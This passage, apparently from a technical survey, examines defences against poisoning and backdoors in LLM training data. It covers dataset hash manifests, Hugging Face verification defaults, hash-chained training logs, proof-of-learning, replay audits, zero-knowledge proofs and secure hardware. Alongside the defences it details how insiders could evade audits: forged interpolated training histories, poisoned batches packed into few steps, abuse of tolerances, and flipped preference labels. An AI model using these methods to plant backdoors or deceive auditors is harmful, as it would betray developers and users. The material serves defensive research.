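The classifier learns from spectrograms, which are pictures of the sound. Hashes of the recordings, spectrograms and labels go into a Merkle tree, and a signature covers the root. Before training, the program recomputes the root from the files on disk and stops if it differs from the signed one. Changing a single label from "truck" to "car", altering a recording, or stamping a backdoor trigger on a spectrogram gives a different root.

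However, Dahme computes the root only after generating the spectrograms. If a dishonest contractor labels 48 trucks as cars before then, the root commits to the wrong labels and every check passes. Dahme lists hashed label files as a control that detects label flipping, but they detect only labels flipped after hashing. Counting errors separately for each type of vehicle would reveal the attack in either case, because nearly all the trucks would be misclassified.

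The same design would suit preference data for LLMs. An insider can train the model toward the worse answers by swapping the labels that show which answer is better, without changing the text, so the developer has to hash the labels along with the text.

Developers also have to decide how finely to hash. With one hash per file, a mismatch might only narrow the search to a file containing a million documents. Hashing each document separately lets them identify the exact document that changed, and the manifest is still fairly small. The hashes for the roughly 155 million documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set would take up 5 GB.

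One manifest is rarely enough, because the files change between download and training. Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021), which made about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged, shrinks each image to 256 pixels by default and recompresses it. The saved file can't match a hash of the original, so the tool has to check the hash during the download. The developer then needs a second manifest for the files used in training. LLM developers face the same problem each time they extract, filter or rewrite text.

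Hashing the original file also does not guarantee that the text extracted from it matches what a reviewer saw. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* studied PDFs that display one text to a person and yield another to extraction software, and found many PDF readers and LLM services vulnerable. A reviewer can open such a file, approve the visible text and record the hash. The hash will still match when the software extracts the hidden text for training, because the attacker never has to change the file. To catch this, the reviewer would have to read the extracted text.

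### Which tools check the hashes

Publishing hashes helps only if someone compares them with the hashes of the downloaded images. By default, *img2dataset* computes and stores the SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads, but does not compare it with the published one. Users have to turn that comparison on and specify which column of the list holds the published hashes. Those who didn't can still compare the stored hashes later to find out which images had changed. The example in the instructions uses MD5, an older hash function for which people can construct two files with the same hash. A stranger who buys an expired domain still couldn't match the hash of somebody else's image, but a person who supplied the original could have prepared a harmless version and a poisoned one with the same hash.

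Many LLM datasets are on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. Its usual loading function can check SHA-256 hashes, but that check is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Build and load*. By default, the function verifies the list of files, the number of splits (such as training and test sets) and the number of examples in each. Replacing 250 documents with 250 poisoned ones would change none of these. When a check fails, Hugging Face suggests that the dataset's author has probably changed the files, and explains how to turn the checks off.

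The lower-level download code offers a little more protection. In the version published as Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, an ordinary download fails if the file is the wrong size, which catches broken connections but not a poisoned file of the same length. A newer storage system requests files by their hashes, but software still has to hash what arrives to confirm it is the right file. *HfHub.Download*, an independent tool for downloading from Hugging Face, checks a file's SHA-256 hash only if the user asks.

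Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a separate command, `hf cache verify`, that users can run for a full comparison of local files with the checksums on the site. One of its examples is a copy of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text for training LLMs. The command reports an error if a file has changed, but by default it only warns about missing or extra files. An intruder who added a file of poisoned documents would therefore trigger only a warning, which an automated pipeline might ignore. An optional setting turns the warning into an error.

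These checks protect against changes between Hugging Face and the developer's disk. They don't help if someone takes over the dataset owner's account and uploads a poisoned version, because the site will list checksums for the poisoned files. Developers can defend against this by requesting a specific past version and by keeping their own manifest from the first download, provided that nobody had compromised the account by then.

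### A public log of datasets

The defences so far depend on the maintainer sending everyone the same list. A hacker who controlled the maintainer's server could send one company a different list, with the addresses of poisoned images and the correct hashes for them. The company's download tool would check every image and find nothing wrong.

Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs modelled on Certificate Transparency. The maintainer would log every address, caption and hash, and download tools could refuse a list that wasn't in the log. The hacker would have to either log the altered list, where the maintainer could see it, or show the company a false version of the log, which witnesses could expose. The maintainer could recognise a false list because it knows which lists it has published, much as a bank knows which certificates it ordered. This works against someone impersonating the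 maintainer, but not against a maintainer who wants to distribute poison, who can log the poisoned list too.

The same arrangement could cover snapshots, so that everyone who downloads a given edition of Wikipedia can confirm they have the same files. Carlini and colleagues would extend it to the download software, because an altered tool could skip the hash check for a few chosen images and report that every image had passed.

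## Logging each model update

A manifest shows which files a developer had on disk, but not what the training program did with them. Training is a series of small updates. In each one, the program reads a batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights so that the model predicts those examples slightly better, and applies the change. If the developer logs every update, an investigator may be able to find when poisoned data entered training.

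Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a log of this kind in *AuditableLLM*. They tested it on fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. These typically have less than 1% as many parameters as the model.

### What each record contains

After each update, the company training the model writes a record with five fields:

- an ID for the update, which can include the ID of the customer who asked for it
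- metadata, such as the type of update, a label for the data and the reason for the update
- a SHA-256 hash of the change in the weights
- the log's previous head, meaning its latest hash before this update
- the time

It then computes the new head:

new head = H(old head ‖ H(metadata ‖ hash of the weight change ‖ time))

The log is a hash chain, so if an employee relabels update 400 to hide that its batch came from a certain contractor, anyone who already has a copy of a later entry's hash can detect the edit.

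The ID does not appear in this formula. Li and colleagues list identifiers as part of the metadata in one passage but separately from it in another. If a company left IDs out of the metadata, someone could swap one customer's ID for another's without changing any hash, and an investigator might blame the wrong customer.

The record does not have to identify the training data, though the company can add a hash of the batch and a signature from the customer who submitted it to the metadata. Without them, the only evidence about the data is a label that the company wrote itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar chain in which every entry includes the step number, the learning rate (which controls how large each update is), and a commitment to the IDs of the examples in the batch.

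### What the auditor checks

Li and colleagues give the auditor this procedure:

1. Start with an expected head, which is either a fixed starting value or a head the auditor already trusts.
2. Read the next record. If the old head stored in it differs from the expected head, reject the log.
3. If copies of the model from before and after the update are available, compute the change in the weights and hash it. If the result differs from the recorded hash, reject the log.
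4. Hash the metadata, the recorded hash of the weight change and the time together.
5. Join the result to the expected head and hash again, which gives the next expected head.
6. Go back to step 2. When no records remain, accept the log.

The procedure never compares the final head with a copy kept elsewhere. An employee could therefore delete the last 50 records, and the rest would still pass. They could also edit any record and recompute everything after it. The auditor could detect either change by comparing the final head with one that an outsider already holds. Li and colleagues have auditors issue signed certificates that include the head, which would allow this check for all records up to the date of the last certificate.

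Only step 3 connects the log to an actual model, and auditors often can't carry it out. Li and colleagues assume that auditors do not see the weights. Such an auditor can check that the records are consistent with one another, but not that they describe the model the company released.

Even an auditor with access to the weights needs copies from just before and just after an update to check the recorded hash of that change. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), a checkpoint of a model with 2.8 billion parameters took up 11.1 GB, and the run had 1,266 updates, so saving a checkpoint after every update would have taken 14 TB. If a company saves a checkpoint only every 250 updates, the auditor can compute the total change between two consecutive checkpoints but can't check it against the 250 recorded hashes, because hashes of separate changes don't add up to a hash of their sum. Logging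 a hash of the complete weights after each update would be better, because the auditor could then check any saved checkpoint without needing the one before it.

### What the tests covered

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters, to predict film ratings. They used MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 ratings that 610 people gave to about 9,000 films.

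A thousand updates took 59.6 seconds without the log and 63.0 seconds with it. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds per update, a slowdown of 5.7%, and nearly all of that time went to hashing. Each record took 611 bytes, so a million updates would need about 611 MB.

Accuracy was 55.39% without the log and 55.24% with it. Logging only reads the weights, so it should not have affected accuracy. The runs used fixed random seeds, so the difference suggests that something else varied between them. The same variation might prevent anyone from reproducing a logged run exactly.

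If the company were training the whole model, each update would change at least a hundred times as many numbers, and hashing them at the same speed would take at least a third of a second. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces this time by splitting the weights into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashing the list of results. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) logged every update of a model with 2 billion parameters by hashing a summary of the weights instead of all of them, which added at most 19% to the training time.

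Li and colleagues tested the security of a 1,000-record log by deleting records, reordering them or corrupting a hash. They tried each kind of tampering 20 times, and the check caught all 60 attempts in about 0.04 seconds each. They did not test attacks that also recompute the later hashes, which the check would have missed.

None of the team's four experiments tests whether the log helps detect poisoning. They cover the log's security and overhead, and whether logging interferes with fine-tuning, with removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, or with an attacker's attempts to work out which examples the model learned from. If someone had added fake five-star ratings to the data, the program would have computed an update from them and logged it like any other. A hash of a harmful update looks as random as a hash of a harmless one, so an auditor reading the log would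 see nothing unusual.

Li and colleagues leave detection to other tools, such as data filters, and the log can record those tools' settings and decisions. If one of those tools finds a poisoned batch, the log can show which customer submitted it and which updates came before it, in case the company wants to return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Invented histories

The design assumes that the company trains the model as it says it does and logs each update at the time, but may later try to edit or delete records. For example, a manager might discover in June that a batch used in March was poisoned and try to remove the evidence. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude a company that trains a model in private and then writes a false log.

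Such a log would be easy to write. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on poisoned data and wants to make it look as if it used a clean dataset. It has the original weights, W₀, and the final weights, W₁₀₀₀. It can invent the 999 models in between by moving from one to the other in equal steps:

Wₖ = W₀ + (k/1000) × (W₁₀₀₀ − W₀)

The company hashes the change from each model to the next, adds plausible timestamps and the hashes of batches from the clean dataset, and links the records into a chain. An auditor with copies of all 1,001 models would still accept this log, because every change matches its hash. Equal steps would look strange to anyone who plotted them, but the company could add noise to vary them.

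Publishing each head during training would stop the company from making up the log afterwards, but the company could still write false entries as training ran. Li and colleagues suggest combining their log with trusted timestamps, secure hardware or proofs that the training took place. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the company has to seal its records before an auditor re-runs randomly chosen steps to check the recorded results.

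Assuming that training is honest is more reasonable when a company keeps the log for its own use, since it has no reason to deceive itself. But an employee who controls the training program has a reason to deceive the company, and can write false entries just as the company could.

### Logging approvals and documents

A log can also record who made each decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log of events such as registering a dataset, starting a fine-tuning run, evaluating a model or deploying it. Staff add entries explaining why they approved a dataset or model or waived a requirement.

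In one of their hypothetical examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the log to find out which model version was running, which dataset its engineers had used for fine-tuning, and who had approved the release. If poisoned data turned out to be the cause, the bank could also see whether someone had waived a check on that dataset.

The log would not identify the batch, because the team's prototype writes entries only at points such as the start of a run or the end of a pass through the data. The prototype also makes the dataset's hash optional. Without the hash, an entry describes the dataset by details such as its name, version, source and number of rows, which can all stay the same if someone replaces some of the examples. Ojewale and colleagues caution that their log gives the order of events, not their causes. A backdoor that testers first notice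 after an update in June could have come from data the model trained on in January. The team describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements.

The training ledger that Xu and colleagues designed for pricing data is more detailed. For each step, it records the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, the model's scores on a set of test examples, and a hash of the weights. If a developer later learns that document 48,113 is poisoned, they can search the ledger for every step that used it. With only a hash of each batch, they would have to guess a batch's exact contents and check whether the hash matched.

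Xu and colleagues say that their ledger doesn't prove that the training happened as recorded. They tested their system on a small text classifier with 12 training examples per subject, not on an LLM. Before hashing the weights, the system writes each one as text, rounded to eight decimal places. For a model with a billion parameters, this would produce roughly 11 GB of text each time the weights are hashed.

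### What a poisoning inquiry needs

Seven pieces of information would be useful to someone investigating a backdoor, and none of these designs requires all of them:

| Information | Li and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in each batch | Optional hash | No | List of IDs |
| Order of the batches | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random seed | No | Once per run | No |
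| Code version | No | Yes | No |
| Configuration | Optional | Once per run | No |
| Hash of the weights | Hash of each change | For saved models | After each step or at chosen checkpoints |
| Person responsible | Customer | Employee who acted or approved | No |

The order matters because the same documents can produce different models. Abdullah X removed the same 20 examples from a run of 20,256 by leaving their places empty, dropping them from their batches, or regrouping the remaining examples into new batches. Each method produced a different model. An investigator who wants to know what the model would have been like without a poisoned document therefore needs to know how the program grouped the others.

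The random seed determines the program's random choices during training. A log of only the data would miss the random-number attack that NIST describes.

Developers often identify their code by its version in Git, a system that stores successive versions of a program. It is safer to hash the code that the training machine runs, because someone could have edited it since it was copied from Git, perhaps adding a line that inserts 250 documents as the data loads. The configuration should include the learning rate, the batch size, and the software and hardware versions.

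The hash of the weights should also cover the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that computes each update. The optimiser keeps running averages from earlier steps, so two models with identical weights but different averages will diverge as training continues.

A log can identify an insider only if it records the name of the employee who started the run or changed the data. Li and colleagues' records can include the name of the customer who asked for an update, but they have no field for the employee who carried it out.

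These records take up little space. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, Abdullah X logged 32 bytes for each example, containing the seed, the learning rate and other settings, and kept a separate list of the examples in order. Together these came to 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. The list took about 170 bytes per example. At that rate, a list of the roughly 155 million documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set would take up about 26 GB. Starting from a saved checkpoint and using the same software, X repeated the run on a single GPU and got exactly the same weights and optimiser state. X did not test training on several GPUs, which is how developers train large models.

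Official guidance already asks for some of this information. The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published by the UK government, tells developers to keep an audit trail for their models, datasets and prompts, partly to help them respond to incidents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the code, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers should record the address of each web page they collect, with the date and time, because of the risk of poisoning. The trade publication AI News reports a similar requirement in a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The address and date could help a developer trace a poisoned page to its source, but the developer would need a list of the documents in each batch to work out when the model learned from it.

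Developers also have to keep the data, code and checkpoints that the log refers to, because they can't reconstruct any of these from a hash.

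## Checking that the log matches the real training run

Suppose a company hires a training provider to fine-tune a model on 6,400 customer conversations, in 200 steps of 32. At step 120, the provider logs the hash of the batch it was supposed to use, but trains on 32 poisoned examples instead. It then logs a hash of the resulting weights and completes the remaining steps as agreed. Every hash check passes, even though the logged batch did not produce the logged weights.

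An auditor can check a logged training step by replaying it. They load the checkpoint from just before the step, train on the recorded batch, and see whether they get the recorded weights. Replaying a whole run takes about as much compute as the original training, so auditors usually want to check only part of it. Two GPUs often get slightly different numbers from the same calculation, so auditors have to either accept small differences, which someone falsifying the log can exploit, or find a way to eliminate them.

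### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a training log that others could check by replay. They were thinking of stolen models and unreliable contractors, not poisoning. The log contains regular checkpoints, the examples used in each batch, signatures of the training data, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads the checkpoint from step t, trains for k steps on the recorded batches, and compares the result W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W. The log passes if the distance between them is below a tolerance δ:

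d(W, W′) < δ

To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because a forged log is likely to contain sudden jumps.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log for a stolen model would take at least as much computing as training it. Even if that were true, it would do little to prevent poisoning. Unlike a thief, who wants to avoid training the model, a poisoner has the resources to train it and only needs to lie about a few batches in the log.

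Forging a log could take little computation. Zhang and colleagues proposed moving from one model to another in steps smaller than the tolerance, much like the invented history in the previous section. They tested this with checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance that let the weights differ by 10%. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that a verifier could block this attack by requiring more frequent checkpoints. They then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked under a range of settings. They also showed that a forger who knows how the verifier chooses which updates to check can steer it towards ones that will pass. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training behaves, and suggested that developers commit to their data in advance.

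The tolerance also makes it possible to lie about the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing examples in a log with others that produce almost the same updates. The log then lists data that was never used in training, but a replay still matches within the tolerance. A poisoner would have to find harmless examples that produce almost the same updates as the poisoned ones, which may be difficult when the poison contains an unusual trigger. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making proof-of-learning efficient enough for large models and secure against cheating as unsolved problems.

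Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test, called proof-of-training-data. A model tends to overfit the examples it has just seen, so a checkpoint should predict the most recent batches unusually well. If it doesn't, the log is probably wrong about those batches. Passing the test is some evidence that the model saw the listed data, but weaker evidence that it saw nothing else.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested simplified versions of both methods on a model with 4 billion parameters. The attack nudged the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within the limit each check imposed. It changed 86% of the targeted answers both with no check and under proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning stopped the attack completely when the verifier compared weights after every step, but the attack always succeeded when the verifier compared them only every 2,000 steps.

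### Sealing the log before choosing the checks

If a dishonest provider knew which steps an auditor would replay, it could perform those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. *ReplayAudit* deals with this by having the provider complete the log before anyone knows which steps the auditor will check. It is meant for a client who outsources LoRA fine-tuning, and it works as follows:

1. **Commit.** The client and provider agree on the base model and the training settings. The client publishes a Merkle root of the dataset.
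2. **Train.** For each step, the provider records hashes of the training state before and after, the batch's position in the dataset, and a proof that the dataset contains it. The record also includes the loss (a measure of the model's errors), the size of the update and the learning rate. Each record links to the one before. Every few steps, the provider saves a full checkpoint, including the optimiser, the random number generator and the current position in the data.
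3. **Seal.** The provider publishes a Merkle root of all the records, the last hash in the chain and a hash of the final weights. The auditor confirms receipt and notes the time.
4. **Challenge.** The auditor takes the next number from a public randomness service, hashes it together with the last hash in the chain, and uses the result to choose steps at random.
5. **Replay.** For each chosen step, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and all the batches and records since then. The auditor replays those steps and compares every result with the record. A missing file counts as a failure.

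The provider can't predict the public random number that determines which steps are checked, so it doesn't know where it can safely cheat. This works only if the provider must commit to one sealed log before the number is published. Otherwise, it could prepare several logs, wait for the number, and submit one in which it didn't cheat on the checked steps.

The auditor accepts only an exact match, so an attacker can't hide changes within an allowed margin of error. To make exact matches possible, the trainer and the auditor both use slower, deterministic versions of the GPU calculations, on the same type of GPU with the same software.

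The auditor has to replay the bad step. If the provider trained on poisoned data at step 120, an auditor who starts from a later checkpoint will load weights that are already poisoned. Every step after that will match its record exactly, because the provider performed those steps correctly.

### The odds of catching a bad step

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are bad, and the auditor picks s at random. The auditor misses every bad step only if all s picks are good. The first pick is good with probability (N − k)/N. If it is, one fewer good step remains, so the second is good with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of picking at least one bad step is therefore:

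P = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

With 200 steps, 10 picks and one bad step, the product is 190/200, or 95%, so the auditor has a 5% chance of catching it. The odds improve if there are more bad steps:

| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance of catching one with 10 picks | Picks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

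Poisoners have a reason to concentrate their examples in a few training steps, because an auditor who checks only some of the steps is then less likely to find them. In a 200-step run with batches of 32, a provider could fit 90 poisoned examples, enough for Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor, into three steps. An auditor who checked 10 steps at random would have a 14.3% chance of picking at least one of those three. If the provider spread the examples over 90 steps, the chance of picking a poisoned step would be 99.8%. This comparison assumes that three heavily poisoned batches would plant the backdoor as well as 90 lightly poisoned ones, which may not be true.

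The formula underestimates the auditor's chances, because replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps between that checkpoint and the chosen step. *ReplayAudit* calculates that in a 200-step run with a checkpoint every five steps, 10 picks would have a 55% chance of covering at least one of five skipped updates. The formula gives 22.8%.

Auditors can also concentrate on steps that look suspicious. In the team's tests, about 80% of the checks went to the 15% of steps with the most unusual changes in loss or update sizes. The team quadrupled the learning rate at five steps in each of three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the suspicious group included 9 of those 15 steps. When the team skipped updates instead, the group included only 1 of 15. The team then timed audits of a smaller model, aiming for a 90% chance of picking a bad step. Focusing on suspicious steps cut the audit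 time by 49% for five learning-rate changes but increased it by 38% for five skipped updates.

The provider reports these numbers, so it can make a bad step look normal by reporting false ones. The auditor would detect this only by replaying that step. The team did not run this comparison with real poisoned batches. Batches of ordinary-looking text with correct labels, like some of Wan and colleagues' examples, might not stand out.

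### An audit of a 7-billion-parameter model

*ReplayAudit* tested a prototype on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, fine-tuned for 100 steps with a checkpoint saved every five steps. The test included a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update's size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor's software then picked ten steps at random: 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74.

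The first seven of the ten picks passed. At step 35 the provider had reported an update of size zero, but the replay gave 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run and stopped. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps, counting repeats. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with about 363 for training. None of the ten picks would have led the auditor to step 19, so the auditor would have missed the false loss report if it had been the only problem. When the team directed the auditor to steps 19 and 51 in separate tests, it rejected both.

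Keeping the records slowed training very little. Hashing the training state added at most 0.74% to the time per step, and writing the records and checkpoints added at most 0.20%. Making the calculations deterministic added far more, 13.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model with text sequences of 512 tokens and 49.5% with sequences of 2,048. With the calculations made deterministic, the team replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced every one bit for bit.

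The prototype leaves out two parts of the protocol. It generates its random numbers locally instead of using a public service. It also checks each batch's hash and position without requiring a proof that the batch belongs to the client's dataset. That proof matters for poisoning because, without it, a provider could train on an undeclared batch and log its true hash, and the replay would still match. The auditor would notice only by comparing the batch with the client's data.

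In the team's simulation of the full protocol, 1, 5 or 10 of 200 steps used undeclared data, and the auditor caught it about as often as the formula predicts. But the auditor never caught poison that was already in the client's dataset when the client committed to it. In a real test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the auditor rejected a run in which the team had swapped a batch.

### Open-1B

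An auditor who doesn't have the same type of GPU as the provider can't use this method. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn, a company that builds software for verifying machine learning, tried to remove that restriction. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model from scratch. Anyone can replay a training step on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same numbers. Gensyn released the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

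The main obstacle is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs combine the pieces in different orders. The results may differ only in the last digit, but each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the weights of two runs gradually diverge even if nobody tampered with either.

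Gensyn's RepOps library adds numbers in the same order on every machine and removes several smaller differences between chips. Some chips round once when calculating a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice. Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. RepOps also replaces each chip maker's random number generator with a single one that calculates each number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

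The auditor also needs the same text in the same order. In most training software, the order depends on how many GPUs are running, so one machine could not replay a cluster's work. Gensyn defined a single fixed stream of data. The seed determines which source (such as web pages or code) supplies the next document, and the order of files and documents within each source. The software joins the documents and cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, GPU number r takes windows r, r + R, r + 2R, and so on. Adding GPUs therefore changes which GPU processes a window, but not which windows belong to a given step.

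At every step, the software hashed the batches, weights, optimiser state and gradients (the directions in which to change the weights). To replay a step, the auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, adds their gradients in the same order as the cluster did, and compares the result with the published hash.

This would expose undisclosed training data whichever way the developer logged it. Suppose a developer slipped 250 extra documents into step 40,000. If it hashed the batches it actually used, the hash wouldn't match the one anyone can compute from the seed and the published dataset. If it logged the proper batches instead, a replay would produce different weights. Even one altered document should change the result, whereas a check with a tolerance might miss it. A developer could still put the 250 documents in the published dataset, but then outsiders could at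 least look for them.

The run used 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps and took 29.5 days. On the same six servers, standard software processed about 1.14 million tokens per second, while Gensyn's processed 217,500 without hashing, which is 5.2 times slower. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step and reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, or 6.7 times slower. Gensyn expects to eliminate most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs. To limit the slowdown, the team also trained most of the model with 8-bit numbers, and the model predicted text slightly less well than a 16-bit version trained with standard software.

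Exact replay adds much less overhead if the client can require the auditor and provider to use the same type of GPU. In *ReplayAudit*, that overhead was at most about 50% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### How much of the run to check

If auditors check a random fraction of the steps, their chance of including one particular step equals that fraction. To have a 90% chance of finding a single altered step, they would have to check 90% of the run. They can check far less if the developer altered more steps. For Open-1B's 80,957 steps, the formula gives:

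| Altered steps | Steps to check for a 90% chance | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,862 | 90% |
| 10 | about 16,650 | 21% |
| 100 | about 1,840 | 2.3% |
| 250 | about 740 | 0.9% |

Most of Open-1B's steps used 4.7 million tokens, so a developer could fit all 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents into one step and still leave more than 90% of it clean. Putting them all in one step might not create a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues spread theirs throughout training. Since later clean training can weaken a backdoor, the developer would probably choose a step near the end. Auditors could therefore check the last few thousand steps more thoroughly.

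One H100 GPU, the type used for the original training, would need about 15 minutes to replay an ordinary step at the speed Gensyn measured on a single server. Checking 740 steps would take it about eight days, and checking 90% of the run would take more than two years. An auditor has to start from a published checkpoint, and these are 100 steps apart, so it would make sense to check whole stretches of 100 steps.

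Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps until together they have covered the whole run. Volunteers who chose steps at random would repeat one another's work and need roughly 960,000 replays on average to cover every step. Someone would therefore have to assign the steps, and also deal with volunteers who approve a step without replaying it. Until honest auditors have checked every step, outsiders cannot rely on Gensyn's claim that the final hash proves the model was trained as declared.

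The volunteers also depend on RepOps, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. Anyone who can't inspect it has to trust that it calculates correctly. It would be safer if a second team wrote its own replay software and got the same hashes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires the provider to show the auditor its data and weights, which many companies would refuse to do. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can instead prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about its private inputs. To do this for a training step, the provider expresses the step as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them.

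*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes proofs that each batch came from a committed dataset and that the optimiser updated the LoRA adapters correctly. The software combines the proofs for all the steps into a single 4 to 6 MB proof, which anyone can check in less than 200 milliseconds. Because this proof covers every step, the provider can't hide an undeclared batch in a step that nobody checks.

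This requires extra computing time from the provider. Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take roughly 5 to 9 hours. For *VeriLoRA* (2025), another system of this kind, *ReplayAudit* cites 122 to 249 seconds per step, or about 34 to 69 hours for 1,000 steps. Replaying a step of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 seconds, although the teams used different models and hardware. According to *ReplayAudit*, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead studies properties of the final checkpoint.

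The proofs also require the provider to train slightly differently. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* replaces ordinary decimal arithmetic with a simpler form and approximates some functions, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. A provider would have to use this version for the real training, because a proof about the simplified calculation does not apply to a model trained the usual way.

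A proof guarantees only what its equations cover. If the designers forget to require that each batch belong to the committed dataset, a provider can train on anything and still produce a valid proof. *ReplayAudit* demonstrated a similar mistake by removing the rule in its own checker that tied each record to its batch. The checker then accepted undeclared data.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. A client could agree on a training program with the provider and afterwards check that the statement identifies that program. The program runs at close to its usual speed, and nobody has to repeat the training.

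However, the client has to trust the company that made the chip and trust that nobody has broken the protection. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI programs running in such hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks from the host machine.

Identifying the program also doesn't identify the data, so the provider could feed poisoned documents to the program the client approved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* makes this point and recommends combining secure hardware with cryptographic proofs. As a simpler precaution, the protected program could hash every batch it loads and include the result in the signed statement. The client could then compare that result with the dataset's Merkle root.

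*Trusting What You Cannot See*, cited in the previous section for its faster hashing, has the provider train on ordinary GPUs and uses secure hardware to help check a sample of the work. Less of the calculation has to fit inside the hardware's protected area, but the client is again relying on a sample.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest training runs give different results on different GPUs, so Su and colleagues designed their system, OVIG, to measure how large those differences can be. Before training, someone replays a short honest run on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients vary. Su and colleagues used ten types and set the limit for acceptable differences at three times the largest they saw.

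The provider saves checkpoints, for example every 2,000 steps, and publishes their Merkle root on a blockchain. A committee replays randomly chosen intervals between checkpoints. For each interval, it calculates gradients from the provider's weights and from the committee's own weights, using the same batch. It sorts the differences by size and compares them with the limit at many points, from the smallest to the largest. A single overall distance, like the one in proof-of-learning, could hide a large change to a few weights.

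The team tested this by cheating in several ways, including skipping part of a batch and using less precise numbers than agreed. OVIG detected every attack in the intervals they checked. Changing one token in the input to Qwen3-4B, the test closest to data poisoning, typically produced gradient differences about 700 times OVIG's limit. The attack that had changed 86% of the chosen answers changed none when it had to stay within that limit.

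The team estimates that checking 5% of a million-step run with a committee of five would add 14.3% to the total computation. The main savings come from keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step, which would cut storage from 90.6 TiB to about 46 GiB. These figures are for training 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

OVIG's users have to trust that most of the committee is honest and that the limit is suitable for their model. Like anyone who checks a sample, the committee can also miss an interval. If it checks 25 of 500 intervals, it has a 5% chance of examining any particular one.

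*ReplayAudit* argues against allowing any tolerance, because a provider could make many changes that are each too small to detect but add up to a large one. Su and colleagues' results suggest that their limit is tight enough to make this difficult. In the 100-step attack, the permitted changes shifted the model's scores for the wrong answers by only a few millionths. But a provider would have far more opportunities in a million steps, and might find a more efficient attack than the one the team tried. Exact replay is safer for a client who can afford it and get matching hardware.

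| Method | What the client has to trust | Added cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReplayAudit* | The random choice of steps, and an auditor who sees the data | 13% to 50% at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit | LoRA audit of a 7-billion-parameter model; exact replay at 14 billion |
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | RepOps, and auditors who cover every step | About 5 times slower, or 7 with hashing | 1.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
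| Zero-knowledge proofs (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | That the equations cover everything important | 17 to 31 seconds per step | LoRA adapters only |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and the chip's protection against intruders | Usually low | No comparable figure |
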